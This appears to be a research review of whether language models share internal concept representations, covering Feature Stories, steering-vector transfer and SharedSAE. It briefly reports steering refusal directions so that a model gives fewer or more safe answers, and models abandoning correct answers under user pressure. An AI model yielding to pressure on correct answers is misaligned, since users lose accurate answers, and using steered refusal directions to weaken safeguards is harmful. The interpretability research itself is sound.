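A better test of agreement between models would build Llama's direction from Qwen's stories and Gemma's from DeepSeek's, then correlate the two models' scores on stories by a third author, preferably a human. If the correlation were 0.85 when both directions came from the same author's stories and 0.83 when they came from different authors' stories, sharing an author would add little to the agreement. A drop to 0.60 would mean that much of the agreement came from sharing an author.

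Researchers could vary the description without writing new stories, because Feature Stories contains some near-duplicate pairs, such as *admitting error* against *hiding error* and *admitting mistakes* against *denying mistakes*. Llama's direction could come from one pair and Gemma's from the other.

### Examples in real text

Scherbakov and colleagues also looked for their concepts in text that was not generated for the study. They took 128,000 exchanges from real chatbot conversations and 128,000 passages from web pages. For each pole of each concept, they picked the 128 texts with the strongest readings from each source and marked the words around each text's five strongest tokens. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, then judged whether the marked words expressed the pole. A text counted as an example if at least one marked passage clearly expressed it.

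All 1,036 concept pairs had at least one example in every model family, and at least 1,025 had 16 or more. About half of the candidate texts passed.

So the directions respond to something outside the synthetic stories. But these candidates are only the top thousandth of the texts, so we learn little about how a model ranks the other 999 in every thousand. We would also need to know how many texts would pass if researchers picked them at random or with an unrelated direction, since one good passage out of as many as five is a lenient standard. The judge also received the same description as the generators, so the original wording still influenced what counted as an example.

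This check also treats each model family separately, so it doesn't show whether Llama and Gemma pick out the same texts. Correlating their scores over the whole sample would show that.

*ExpertLens* gives some evidence that agreement isn't limited to one collection. It represents a concept by the individual neurons that respond to it, rather than by a direction, and reports that these representations are stable across models and datasets. But its example is the concept *cat*, and a writer has much less freedom in portraying a cat than in portraying honesty.

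### How much of a direction is vocabulary?

Stories at opposite poles of a concept tend to contain different words. "Sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 English stories about admitting error and in none of the 200 about hiding it.

To test how well word frequencies alone could distinguish the stories, Scherbakov and colleagues built a difference-in-means direction without a language model. They turned each English story into a list of word and two-word-phrase frequencies, giving more weight to words that few stories use. They computed the direction from these lists and used it to score stories they had held back. The median AUROC over all concept pairs was 0.986, and 0.984 after they removed 107 common words such as "the" and "to".

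That is about as good as the language models' directions, which had median AUROCs of 0.985 to 0.997 with 128 stories per pole, though on stories in five languages. By the formula for pole separation, two rankings that each have an AUROC of 0.986 but don't otherwise agree have an expected correlation of about 0.71. So if two models' story scores correlate at 0.8 on a mixed set, word choice alone could account for most of that correlation.

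Honesty is a better test concept than most because its stories use similar words for both poles, so a model has to rely more on what happens in the story. For *truthfulness* against *lying*, the word score had an AUROC of only 0.834, which gives an expected correlation of about 0.33. The same is true of *egoism* against *altruism*, where the AUROC was 0.719.

The researchers then tested whether the models' directions depend on the most distinctive words. For ten concept pairs, they found the 30 words most typical of each pole and replaced them everywhere with bland nouns such as "thing" or "place". They rebuilt the Qwen3-8B direction from the altered stories and compared it with the original. As a control, they replaced 60 other words. Six of the ten results are:

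| Concept | Cosine after replacing distinctive words | Cosine after replacing other words | AUROC from words alone, without common words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Empathy for the vulnerable | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Self-preservation | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Legalism | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Universalism | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Utilitarian push | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

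Eight of the ten cosines were between 0.94 and 0.98, so the directions for those eight concepts don't depend on a few dozen giveaway words. The clear exception is *utilitarian push*, whose direction shifted by almost 40 degrees.

The experiment doesn't show that vocabulary is unimportant. The word score uses every word in the stories, so it may still work after 60 of them are replaced. Running it on the altered stories would show whether it does. A model can also guess many of the missing words. If a character says "I'm so thing about what I did", the sentence is still obviously an apology. And the test covers ten concepts, one language and one model, so it doesn't show whether two models would still agree on the altered stories.

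The language hold-out is stronger evidence against simple word matching. A direction built without Mandarin stories still separates Mandarin stories almost perfectly, even though Mandarin shares almost no words with the other four languages. But the direction could be responding to apologies in any language rather than to whether the character is telling the truth. Testing this would require stories about liars who apologize a lot and honest people who never do.

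A token-by-token analysis of Qwen3-8B leaves the same ambiguity. Scherbakov and colleagues measured how far each of 3.3 million story tokens extends along the concept direction. Near the first layer, this value correlated at 0.36 with how typical the current word is of one pole, but the correlation fell to 0.075 by the last layer. In layer 22, the value correlated at 0.44 with the preceding words. The middle layers therefore accumulate information over the story, but tracking the plot and keeping a running tally of loaded words would both produce this pattern.

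### Removing a nuisance score

A researcher can also leave the stories unchanged and remove the effect of word choice statistically. Suppose that models A and B have story scores that correlate at 0.8, and that each correlates at 0.85 with a word-count or sentiment score Z. We predict each model's scores from Z, keep only the prediction errors, and correlate those. The result is the partial correlation,

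$$r_{AB\cdot Z} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AZ}\,r_{BZ}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AZ}^2)(1-r_{BZ}^2)}} = \frac{0.8 - 0.7225}{1 - 0.7225} \approx 0.28.$$

The two models still agree a little after we remove Z, but most of the original 0.8 has gone. The drop depends heavily on how closely the models track Z:

| Each model's correlation with Z | What remains of a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.78 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 |
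| 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.85 | 0.28 |

For each model, Scherbakov and colleagues ranked the 1,036 concept pairs by how well directions from separate samples of stories agreed. The rankings from Qwen and Llama correlated at 0.951. A simple measure of how similar the two poles' vocabularies are correlated with this ranking at 0.649 in Qwen and 0.593 in Llama. Controlling for this measure lowers the correlation between the two rankings to about 0.92, which is approximate because the figures come from slightly different layers. Vocabulary similarity therefore helps predict which concepts have stable directions, but it explains little of the agreement between the two models' rankings.

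For story scores, a large drop in correlation is hard to interpret if the set includes stories from both poles. If a model separates the poles perfectly, its ranking correlates at 0.87 with the bare label "honest" or "deceptive". Any score that separates the poles well, including the word score above, will therefore correlate strongly with both models' scores, whether or not the models use the same words. Removing the label alone reduces a correlation of 0.8 to 0.2, the average correlation within the poles.

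The calculation is more informative within one pole. If two models' scores correlate at 0.5 among the honest stories, and each model's scores correlate at 0.4 with story length, controlling for length leaves a correlation of about 0.40, so length doesn't explain most of the agreement.

These are the obvious nuisance scores to test on Feature Stories:

| Nuisance | How to handle it | What we know from Feature Stories |
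|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Score each story with a direction or classifier built from other text | Good against bad is the largest contrast in all three models |
| Length | Count the words | The prompt asks for 200 to 400 words |
| Genre | Correlate within each genre | Directions carry over to omitted genres |
| Language | Correlate within each language | Mandarin differs from the other four |
| Naming the concept | Check whether the story contains the pole's name | For the median pair, no story does |

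For sentiment, a researcher could use the direction that Scherbakov and colleagues built from Amazon reviews. That direction separated one-star from five-star reviews in Qwen3-8B with an AUROC of 0.978.

The language of the stories could contribute to the agreement, because the models respond to language in similar ways. For each setup, the researchers subtracted one story's activation from the other's. Within a typical concept, they could distinguish the differences for Mandarin stories from those for stories in other languages with an AUROC of 0.94 in Qwen, 0.98 in Llama and 0.99 in Gemma. In the middle layers, the extra Mandarin component is only 9 to 12 percent as long as the concept vector. But part of it is common to many concepts, so it could shift the scores of Mandarin stories for reasons that have little to do with honesty.

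Partial correlation can remove too little or too much. If the sentiment score is noisy, with a reliability of 0.8, each model in the first example would correlate with it at about 0.76 instead of 0.85. The partial correlation would then be 0.53 instead of 0.28, and the models would seem to share much more beyond sentiment than they do. Approval may also be part of what people mean by honesty, in which case removing sentiment removes some of the concept. It makes sense to report the correlation with and without controlling for each nuisance score.

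### Do identical prompts inflate agreement?

Scherbakov and colleagues presented the same stories in five formats:

- the story alone;
- the story under a heading that names both poles and includes the description;
- the story as a user's message;
- the story as an assistant's reply to "Generate a short story";
- the story as an assistant's reply to a request that names both poles and includes the description.

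All the directions come from the story tokens only. A heading that is the same for both poles should mostly cancel when we subtract one pole from the other.

The story alone and the story under a heading gave the most similar directions, with average cosines of 0.972 to 0.983 across the three models. The story alone and the reply to the detailed request gave the least similar, at 0.897 to 0.923. The researchers call the directions "almost identical", which seems generous for a cosine of 0.90. Some of the difference between directions may not be due to the prompt, because the researchers ran the first two formats on the base models and the other three on the instruction-tuned versions.

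Changing the format barely moves the direction for *comforting* against *tormenting*. It moves the directions for *verbosity* and *working backward from the goal* more, probably because these concepts concern how an answer is written. The three families largely agree on which concepts are sensitive to format, with an average rank correlation of 0.83. Some of the format-sensitive problem-solving concepts are also among those for which the families' tables of cosines agree least.

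Using the same prompt for every model can create agreement if the prompt affects the same concepts in each one. Suppose honesty contributes 6 units of variance to each model's story scores, the prompt contributes 2, and the model's own noise contributes 2. Suppose also that two models agree perfectly on the honesty part. If they get the same prompt and it affects them in the same way, they share 8 of the 10 units, so their scores correlate at 0.8. If they get different prompts with unrelated effects, they share only 6 units and the correlation is 0.6. Without any prompt effect, the correlation would be 6/8, or 0.75, so using the same prompt overstates the agreement by 0.05 in this example, while using different prompts understates it by 0.15.

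Bux and colleagues may have seen such an effect in their study of vision-language encoders. Putting the adjectives into a sentence template raised agreement about as much on the irrelevant axes as on the affective ones, so at least some of the gain was not specific to the impressions they wanted to study.

The two formats that name the poles give every model the intended contrast before the story begins, so agreement may partly reflect how well the models use that description. Giving each model only the story avoids this problem. A researcher could also put bounds on the prompt's effect by correlating the models' scores both when the models get the same format and when they get different ones.

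### Reading, generating and numerical precision

The largest effects of method come from Jeong, who built emotion vectors in Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in several ways. In the reading method, the model processes ready-made passages about each emotion. In the generating method, the model writes the passages itself, and the vector comes from its activations partway through. He then compared the tables of cosines between emotions within each model:

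| What differs between the two sets of vectors | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or generating | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| Eight settings of the generating method | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, when generating | 0.215 | 0.527 |
| Reading at 16 bits or generating at 8 bits | 0.409 | 0.325 |

When Jeong used the reading method throughout, different model families agreed at 0.834 on average. On these figures, applying two methods to one model gives much less agreement than applying one method to two models. If that holds up, the high agreement between models depends on how the vectors are built, and we can't assume that it extends to other methods.

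But the figures look unreliable. In Mistral, changing both the method and the precision gives a higher correlation (0.409) than changing either alone. The three lower values for Mistral all involve the same set of vectors, which the model generated at 16 bits. If that set was mostly noise, it would explain all three.

There are reasons to expect noise. The eight settings include the number of prompts, the number of samples, the layer and the token position. One version used five prompts with ten samples each, while the other apparently used one prompt and one sample for each emotion. In Feature Stories, even directions from eight stories per pole agree poorly with one another. The version with fifty samples may not be much better, because the model always picked the most probable next token and so would have written the same passage ten times unless the prompts varied.

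Jeong also describes the conditions inconsistently. In the main text, he treats two of them as identical but reports different results for each, while in a figure caption he describes them as different. The caption fits the results better, so the table above follows it. These results are a good reason to avoid mixing methods across models, but the exact values are too uncertain to rely on heavily.

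The precision result probably matters little for the story test. Rounding the numbers differently can change one word of a generated passage, which may change everything after it, so the comparison between 16 and 8 bits also compares different texts. When every model reads the same fixed stories, precision can affect only the activations.

The choice of software seems to matter even less. Jeong extracted the same vectors from Llama 3.2 3B with two software libraries, and the average cosine between the two versions was 0.999998.

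### Which layer?

Two models compared at the same relative depth may be at different stages of processing a concept. In each layer, a component called the MLP adds its output to the residual stream. Scherbakov and colleagues found that in the early middle layers, this output points against the final concept direction and so weakens it, while later MLPs strengthen it. The change comes at layer 19 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 23 of 42 in gemma-2-9b. Halfway through the models, Llama's MLPs are therefore already strengthening the concept while those in Qwen and Gemma are still weakening it.

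The best layer also differs between models. The directions classified stories best 61 percent of the way through Qwen3-8B, 44 percent through Llama and 52 percent through Gemma. In Jeong's study, the emotion vectors were most distinct 54 percent of the way through Qwen 2.5 but only 38 to 39 percent through the two Llama models. Matching layers by relative depth can therefore pair one model's best layer with a worse one in another, which would lower the correlation even if both models represent the concept equally well.

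Choosing each model's layer by its own AUROC on separate stories avoids this, but only if the AUROCs differ enough between layers. Scherbakov and colleagues chose layers using directions built from 128 stories per pole instead of the full 1,000, which would have put the AUROC for nearly every concept close to the maximum.

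## Can one model use another model's concept representations, and do the two then behave alike?

A language model can make some use of another model's internal states. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) took one model's activation for "France", rotated and rescaled it, and put it in place of a second model's activation for "Germany". Given the prompt "The capital of Germany is", the second model often answered "Paris". Results for behavioral concepts such as refusal are less consistent, and models that represent concepts similarly can still behave very differently.

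### Why transfer is a stronger test than correlation

A rank correlation between story scores doesn't measure what either model writes, so two models could rank stories identically along directions that have no effect on their output. Researchers also usually derive both directions from the same stories, so quirks of those stories can make the rankings agree.

Steering Gemma with a direction mapped from Llama can avoid both problems, as long as the researcher fits the map on ordinary texts that aren't about honesty.

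Gemma is given no honesty stories in this test, so the mapped direction can work only if honesty is related to the fitting texts in much the same way in both models. If the researcher fitted the map on honest and deceptive stories instead, it could learn to turn one model's honesty direction into the other's, and success would be much weaker evidence that the models represent honesty similarly.

We also need to compare the effect on Gemma's output with the effects of adding Gemma's own honesty direction and a random direction of the same length. The first comparison shows roughly how large an effect to hope for, and the second shows how much the output changes when we add any direction of that length.

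### Least-squares maps and rotations

Let $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ hold the two models' activations on the same texts, one column per text, after subtracting each model's average. The least-squares map is the table of numbers $W$ that brings $WZ_A$ as close as possible to $Z_B$:

$$W = Z_B Z_A^\top\,(Z_A Z_A^\top)^{-1}.$$

The inverse exists only if there are more texts than entries in model A's residual stream. With fewer texts, researchers can use ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large entries in $W$.

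Cheng and colleagues allow only a rotation $R$ and a single scale factor $s$:

$$\hat z_B = \mu_B + sR\,(z_A - \mu_A), \qquad R = UV^\top, \qquad s = \frac{\lVert Z_B\rVert}{\lVert Z_A\rVert}.$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the two averages, and $U$ and $V$ come from the singular value decomposition $Z_B Z_A^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$. The decomposition splits the product into a rotation, a separate stretch along each axis, and another rotation. Dropping the stretches $\Sigma$ leaves the rotation that best aligns the two models, and $s$ then scales the result to the right overall spread.

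A successful least-squares map is weaker evidence of similarity than a successful rotation because it can stretch some directions more than others. Suppose formality varies a hundred times as much as honesty in model A, while the two vary equally in model B. A least-squares map can magnify the small variation in honesty in A until it matches B. Its success would show that A contains some information about honesty, but a rotation would fail because it can't change how much honesty varies relative to formality.

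A rotation with one scale factor, unlike a general linear map, can fit perfectly only if the distances between texts in the two models already match up to that factor. But a rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters, so it also needs testing on texts that weren't used to fit it.

If model B's activations were exactly a copy of model A's, rotated and rescaled by a factor $s$, the two models would rank stories identically. B's honesty direction would be the same rotated and rescaled copy of A's, so every dot-product story score in B would be $s^2$ times the score in A, plus a constant. But two models can also rank a set of stories identically when their activations are not rotated copies of each other.

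### Carrying steering vectors between models

In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted linear maps between language models and used them to transfer steering vectors from one model to another. The transferred vectors controlled the second model's behavior, and vectors from smaller models could control larger ones. That would be useful because finding a direction takes less compute in a small model.

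They also found that the linear map generalized across concepts, so the same map could align and steer with vectors for different concepts. This generalization is the main evidence for shared structure, because linear maps are so flexible that success on the concepts used for fitting would have been weak evidence.

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, give every model the same 300 prompts, which they call anchors. They describe a direction by its cosine with each anchor's activation, after subtracting the average over the anchors. A direction in any model is therefore a list of 300 numbers, whatever the model's width, and they don't need to fit a map between models. The method is related to RSA but uses fixed prompts as reference points instead of other concepts.

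To steer a new model, they average the lists from several source models into one list $c$. They then add up the new model's own anchor activations $\hat a_i$ (centered and scaled to length 1), with the averaged numbers as weights:

$$v_{\text{new}} = \sum_{i=1}^{300} c_i\,\hat a_i.$$

For example, if the refusal directions in Llama and Qwen have a high cosine with those models' activations for the harmful anchor prompts, the new model's refusal direction will lean toward the new model's activations for the same prompts. The method needs no examples of refusal in the new model.

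Kim and Han tried this on instruction-tuned models from five families: Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma. For ten behavioral axes, they computed difference-in-means directions from 100 pairs of prompts, using the activation at the last token. The table shows half of the axes. Its averages follow from the cosines they report for each pair of models:

| Axis | Prompts at the two poles | Mean cosine among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi | Mean cosine between these four and Gemma |
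|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Math word problems, non-math exam questions | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | Harmful requests, benign requests | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Factual | Exam questions, opinion-survey questions | 0.83 | -0.12 |
| Sentiment | Positive and negative sentences | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Science | Hard science questions, non-science exam questions | 0.57 | -0.08 |
| All ten axes | | 0.79 | 0.19 |

The 0.79 probably overstates the agreement somewhat. Kim and Han chose each model's layer to maximize the reported agreement, though this may not matter much, since using the same relative depth in every model changed their detectors' accuracy very little. A bigger concern is that four of the ten axes, including math and factual, take their two poles from different benchmarks, so the direction can capture a benchmark's style as well as the behavior. Some anchors also come from the same benchmarks as the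 poles, although no prompt appears in both. Part of the agreement on math, for instance, may show only that every model can recognize questions from a particular benchmark.

The steering results are harder to explain away. Kim and Han built directions from the other four families and added them to Mistral 7B's activations. The table shows how much the output changed between the strongest push against the direction and the strongest push along it:

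| What they measured in Mistral | Direction from other families | Mistral's own direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of safe answers, prompts like those behind the direction | +0.22 | +0.31 | +0.03 |
| Share of safe answers, JailbreakBench | +0.43 | +0.44 | +0.07 |
| Share of safe answers, XSTest | +0.46 | +0.55 | +0.02 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.23 | +0.50 | +0.07 |
| Anger minus joy | +0.53 | +1.17 | -0.12 |

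The borrowed directions had 45 to 98 percent of the effect of Mistral's own. Kim and Han's refusal rate is the share of answers that an automatic judge rated safe, so a vague or confused reply would also count as a refusal. But for gender and race bias, neither the borrowed direction nor Mistral's own had a consistent effect. On math problems, a strong push in either direction cut Mistral's accuracy from 64 percent to less than 10 percent.

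### Why was Gemma the exception?

Gemma's directions had a similarity of only 0.19 to the other families', and its factual and science directions pointed slightly the opposite way from theirs. A classifier trained on the other four families to identify which of the ten axes a prompt belonged to was right 16 percent of the time in Gemma, compared with 80 to 86 percent in the others and 10 percent by chance. A smaller Gemma model also differed from the other families, so the cause isn't one faulty copy.

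Kim and Han describe this pattern but don't explain it. A difference in how Gemma organizes concepts is unlikely to be the cause. Scherbakov and colleagues used the same model, gemma-2-9b-it, and found that its table of concept cosines closely matched those of Qwen and Llama. In the factual-recall experiment, exchanging activations between Llama and the base version of the 9B model worked about as well as it did between Llama and other models.

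The method itself seems a more likely cause. The anchor cosines would be misleading if a few very large coordinates dominated Gemma's activations, because every cosine would then mostly reflect those coordinates. Reading only the last token could also matter, since that token belongs to the chat format and each model family has its own format. Both are guesses, but the first is easy to test by rescaling the coordinates, and the second by averaging over all the tokens.

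Gemma seems to have the information. Classifiers trained on the other families still separated exam questions from opinion questions in Gemma with an AUROC of 0.83, even though the directions had a cosine of -0.12. A low cosine under one method is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept or represents it in an unusual way.

### Swapping in another model's "France"

Cheng and colleagues tested 12 base models from eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. Their 8,800 facts each consist of a subject and an answer, linked by one of 16 relations such as a country's capital or a book's author. According to a common account of how models recall facts, the early and middle layers build a representation of the subject at its last token, and later layers use it to look up the answer. The researchers call this representation the key. They transferred only the key from one model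 to another, and the second model's own weights produced the answer.

For each of 20 ordered pairs of models, they used only facts that both models could recall. They split the facts by subject, so a country used to fit the rotation never appeared in the test. They fitted the rotation on fewer than 5,000 facts, chose the two layers on a second set, and measured accuracy on a third. A swap counted as a success if the second model gave the answer that belongs to the first model's subject.

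The median accuracy was 41 percent, ranging from 34 to 46 percent. Random and shuffled rotations never exceeded 2.2 percent. When the researchers swapped in the second model's own activation for "France", the median was only 55 percent, presumably because other layers and tokens still carried information about Germany. The rotated activation was therefore about three-quarters as accurate as the model's own.

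Whether two models came from the same family made little difference. The nine pairs within a family, such as two sizes of Qwen, averaged about 42 percent, and the 11 pairs from different families averaged about 40 percent. Jeong's emotion tables showed a clearer gap between families, but most of the within-family comparisons there were between base and tuned versions of a single model.

More flexible maps rarely did better than the rotation:

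| Map | Pairs where it was better | No significant difference | Pairs where it was worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, rescaled | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Rotation after equalizing the variances | 2 | 13 | 5 |
| Small trained neural network | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Ridge regression | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Rotation with the least-squares scale | 0 | 7 | 13 |

This suggests that a map gains little from learning to stretch activations. Ordinary ridge regression did poorly, but restoring the spread of its predictions removed nearly all of its disadvantage, so the result doesn't show that flexibility is harmful. When a map can't predict an activation exactly, least squares favors predictions close to the average, and the resulting signal may be too weak to override the original prompt.

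The rotations can also be chained. Rotating from model A to model B and then to model C kept a median of 99 percent of the accuracy of rotating directly from A to C. We would expect this if each model's keys were a rotated version of one common arrangement. If each rotation had only exploited a peculiarity of its own pair, errors should have built up along the chain.

A rotation between models can keep most of its accuracy without using their full width. Cheng and colleagues reduced each model to the 256 directions along which its activations varied most, which is a sixteenth of the width of Llama-3.1-8B. The rotation fitted on those directions kept a median of 74 percent of the full rotation's accuracy.

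They also tested "dark memories", facts that the second model appears to store but fails to recall. A rotated activation from another model recovered 18 percent of them. They suggest that a model can fail to recall a fact in its weights because it represents the subject badly. This explanation assumes that the rotated activation carries only the subject. If it also carried some of the answer, the second model would need to recall less from its own weights.

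### Are countries a good stand-in for honesty?

*Plato's Key* gives strong evidence that facts about named things transfer between models, but honesty is probably harder to transfer than "France" because the two concepts differ in several ways.

A country's name refers to the same thing in almost any text, and encyclopedias in every language link it to the same capital, currency and neighbors, so any two models trained on web text will have learned much the same associations. Writers disagree much more about what counts as honest, such as whether a tactful silence or a sincere mistake is deceptive.

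A name also has an identifiable location in the text. The key for "France" is at its last token. But a story can show honesty through a confession on one page and its consequences on the next, so story scores average over hundreds of tokens, and there may be no single activation to swap.

The swap also replaces the model's whole activation at that token and layer, whereas a concept direction is one direction among thousands. A rotation could align whole activations well enough to identify a country and still misplace the honesty direction, especially if honesty hardly varies among the texts used to fit the rotation. The rotations in *Plato's Key* were fitted on the subjects of factual statements, so they provide no direct evidence about where a rotation would place a direction for character or conduct.

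Success is also easier to define for facts than for honesty. When the prompt asks about Germany, a model either answers "Paris" or doesn't, and it is very unlikely to do so by accident. Steering toward honesty changes a long answer by degrees, and strong steering in almost any direction makes an answer shorter, vaguer or more apologetic, which a judge might mistake for honesty.

Feature Stories would allow a much closer test. A researcher could fit a rotation between Llama and Gemma on stories about unrelated concepts, use it to map Llama's honesty direction into Gemma, and rank new stories in Gemma with both the mapped direction and Gemma's own. Steering Gemma with each direction would show whether they have the same effect. Mapped directions for other concepts, such as compassion, would be the most useful controls, since they might also make the output sound more honest.

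### One dictionary for several models

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reproduce each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands of directions. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

Dictionaries from separately trained models can look alike without being interchangeable. McCann (2026) compared separately trained models with at most 70 million parameters. By the usual cosine measure, the features of two dictionaries matched at 98 percent, but one model's dictionary reproduced another's activations worse than always predicting the average activation would. After McCann fitted a single rotation on one batch of activations, dictionaries and steering vectors transferred between models without retraining.

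*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) built one dictionary from the start for four base models, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 series, with about a billion parameters each. Each model has its own encoder, which turns activations into feature strengths, and its own decoder, which turns feature strengths back into activations. The four models share one feature numbering, so feature 500 should mean the same thing in each.

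Sharing costs little accuracy. The common dictionary explained 80.3 percent of the variance in the models' activations, compared with 83.1 percent for separate dictionaries.

But the training objective directly rewards sharing features, so some agreement is inevitable after training. Half the time, the four encoders jointly select 128 features that every model must use for a stretch of text. The other half of the time, one randomly chosen model determines the features for all four. Each decoder must also reconstruct its own model's activation from the feature strengths of each of the other models.

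Ognev and colleagues acknowledge this and test each model without votes from the others. This matters because an earlier system, SPARC, had feature strengths that correlated more closely across models than SharedSAE's when the models voted together. When each model chose alone, SPARC's agreement dropped below SharedSAE's, and the variance it explained in Gemma fell from 63 to 25 percent.

| What they compared across models | Result | Does the training reward it? |
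|---|---|---|
| Features that all four models pick for the same token, each choosing alone | 59 of 128 | Yes |
| Strength of the same feature on the same tokens (median correlation) | 0.785 | Yes |
| How clearly a feature's description identifies its texts (correlation) | 0.91–0.93 | Not directly |
| How far changing a feature has the effect its description predicts (correlation) | 0.37–0.46 | No |

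As Ognev and colleagues emphasize, they never trained the system to give features the same meaning in each model, but the third row partly follows from the first two. If a feature responds to the same tokens with similar strength in every model, a description of those tokens will fit every model about equally well. The fourth row covers a feature's effect on the output, which the training doesn't target, and agreement there is much weaker. The researchers describe the functional alignment as partial.

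Only some of the features have usable descriptions. With one description per feature, 17 percent of the comparisons met the researchers' standard of clarity in at least one model.

They cite their results on new models to answer the objection that training imposes the sharing. They froze the dictionary and trained only an encoder and decoder for a model not used in the original training. Hunyuan-1.8B, from a different developer, did as well with the frozen dictionary as with its own, and so did the instruction-tuned version of Llama. In the held-out models, feature strengths matched those of the original models at 0.785, the same figure as before.

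This is good evidence that the dictionary isn't specific to the four original models, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The new encoder is itself a fairly flexible fitted map, and it also trains on the features that the original models select. When the researchers instead aligned the held-out Gemma model with a simple linear map, the feature strengths still correlated at 0.722, but the dictionary explained only 69 percent as much variance as Gemma's own. Training the whole system on mismatched texts would show how much agreement the objective can produce on its own.

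### Does shared structure lead to shared behavior?

Models with the same representations need not behave alike. For example, two models with identical activations up to layer 20 would rank stories identically by honesty score, but their later layers could use that score differently, so that a high score makes a confession more likely in one model and less likely in the other. Braun and colleagues, whose work *Convergence Without Understanding* cites, proved that similarity in representation and similarity in behavior can be completely dissociated in a simplified type of network.

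*Convergence Without Understanding* tests whether models with similar representations also reason similarly. It covers 16 instruction-tuned models from eight families and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. Most of the analysis uses CKA to compare the activations of 14 of these models at the last token of each problem. The paper reports three ways in which similar representations do not accompany similar reasoning.

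The 14 models were more alike on problems that at most four of them solved (0.897) than on problems that at least ten solved (0.830). The paper attributes this to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Attention was more spread out on hard problems, which could blur the differences between models. Edamadaka and colleagues found something similar in models of materials, which performed poorly on unfamiliar molecules and represented them almost identically.

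But the difference is inconsistent across subjects. It was 0.110 for science, 0.084 for misconceptions, 0.007 for common sense and -0.122 for mathematics, an average of only 0.02. The measure of difficulty is also doubtful. Qwen-2.5-14B solved 51 percent of the problems and Qwen-2.5-1.5B solved 55 percent, even though the first model is nine times larger. Some problems may count as "hard" only because the scoring program failed to find the answer in a model's output.

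The second result is that similarity drops sharply late in the models. The paper splits each model at the first layer where a simple classifier can predict, better than chance, whether the answer will be correct. CKA averaged 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. This would fit with models processing a problem in similar ways but producing answers differently.

Other results give reason to doubt the 0.274. The same paper reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison. In SharedSAE, which uses activations from about 85 percent of the way through each model, one model's feature strengths still explained about 75 percent of the variance in another's. That figure is somewhat inflated because the features were chosen using all the models. Scherbakov and colleagues found that the concept tables of Qwen and Llama agreed more closely toward the later layers. A drop in agreement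 near the very end is plausible, since the last layers prepare a choice among each model's own tokens, but the evidence for a sharp drop halfway through is weak.

The third result concerns whether models use the information they share. The researchers trained a classifier on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly. When they applied it to another model, it was right 66 percent of the time. After they removed the directions the classifier relied on, only 1.5 percent of the answers changed, or 5.5 percent on a larger set of problems. They conclude that models share information about correctness that has almost no effect on their answers.

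However, the classifier is only about three points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome, which would be right 62.9 percent of the time. Removing the directions behind such a weak prediction should change little, whether or not the models use the information they share. It also isn't obvious that a model needs a signal about whether its answer will be right in order to produce that answer. The method would be more convincing with a concept that the classifier detects reliably, such as honesty in Feature Stories, and with random directions removed for comparison.

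### Opposite habits, similar emotion vectors

Jeong compared representation and behavior directly in one pair of models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B. The two models' tables of cosines between emotions correlated at 0.813, close to the average for the study. The behavioral data came from an earlier test of what he calls compliance, which measures whether a model gives way when a user insists on a wrong answer and whether it follows instructions about format. The test does not measure whether a model refuses harmful requests.

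When a user disputed a correct answer for five turns, Qwen gave up its answer in eight of ten conversations and Llama in two. But Llama was better at following instructions such as "Respond in exactly 3 sentences", scoring 0.85 to Qwen's 0.61. Jeong concludes that these differences in behavior arise downstream of the emotion representations that the models share.

The difference in yielding is probably real, since chance would produce one that large only about 2 percent of the time. The difference in following formats is less certain, because it rests on six tasks for Qwen and eight for Llama. The conclusion needs evidence from more than one pair of models. We would also need to know whether models with similar habits have emotion tables that match better than 0.813, which would mean that behavior and representation are connected after all.

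Emotion vectors may also be the wrong representations to compare, since how a model arranges *gloomy* relative to *sad* has no obvious bearing on whether it defends a correct answer. Qwen and Llama might differ in how they represent confidence or social pressure, and their behavior could differ for that reason rather than because of something downstream. Feature Stories includes *conformity* against *independence*, which is much closer to this behavior. A researcher could measure how often each of a dozen models abandons a correct answer under pressure, then check whether models that rank the conformity stories alike also do so at similar rates.

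Steering experiments test something different from Jeong's comparison. In Kim and Han's experiment, a direction derived from other model families made Mistral give more safe answers, so steering along it has a similar effect in different models. This similarity doesn't determine how often each model refuses without steering. Two models could respond identically to an added honesty direction and still differ greatly in how often they lie.
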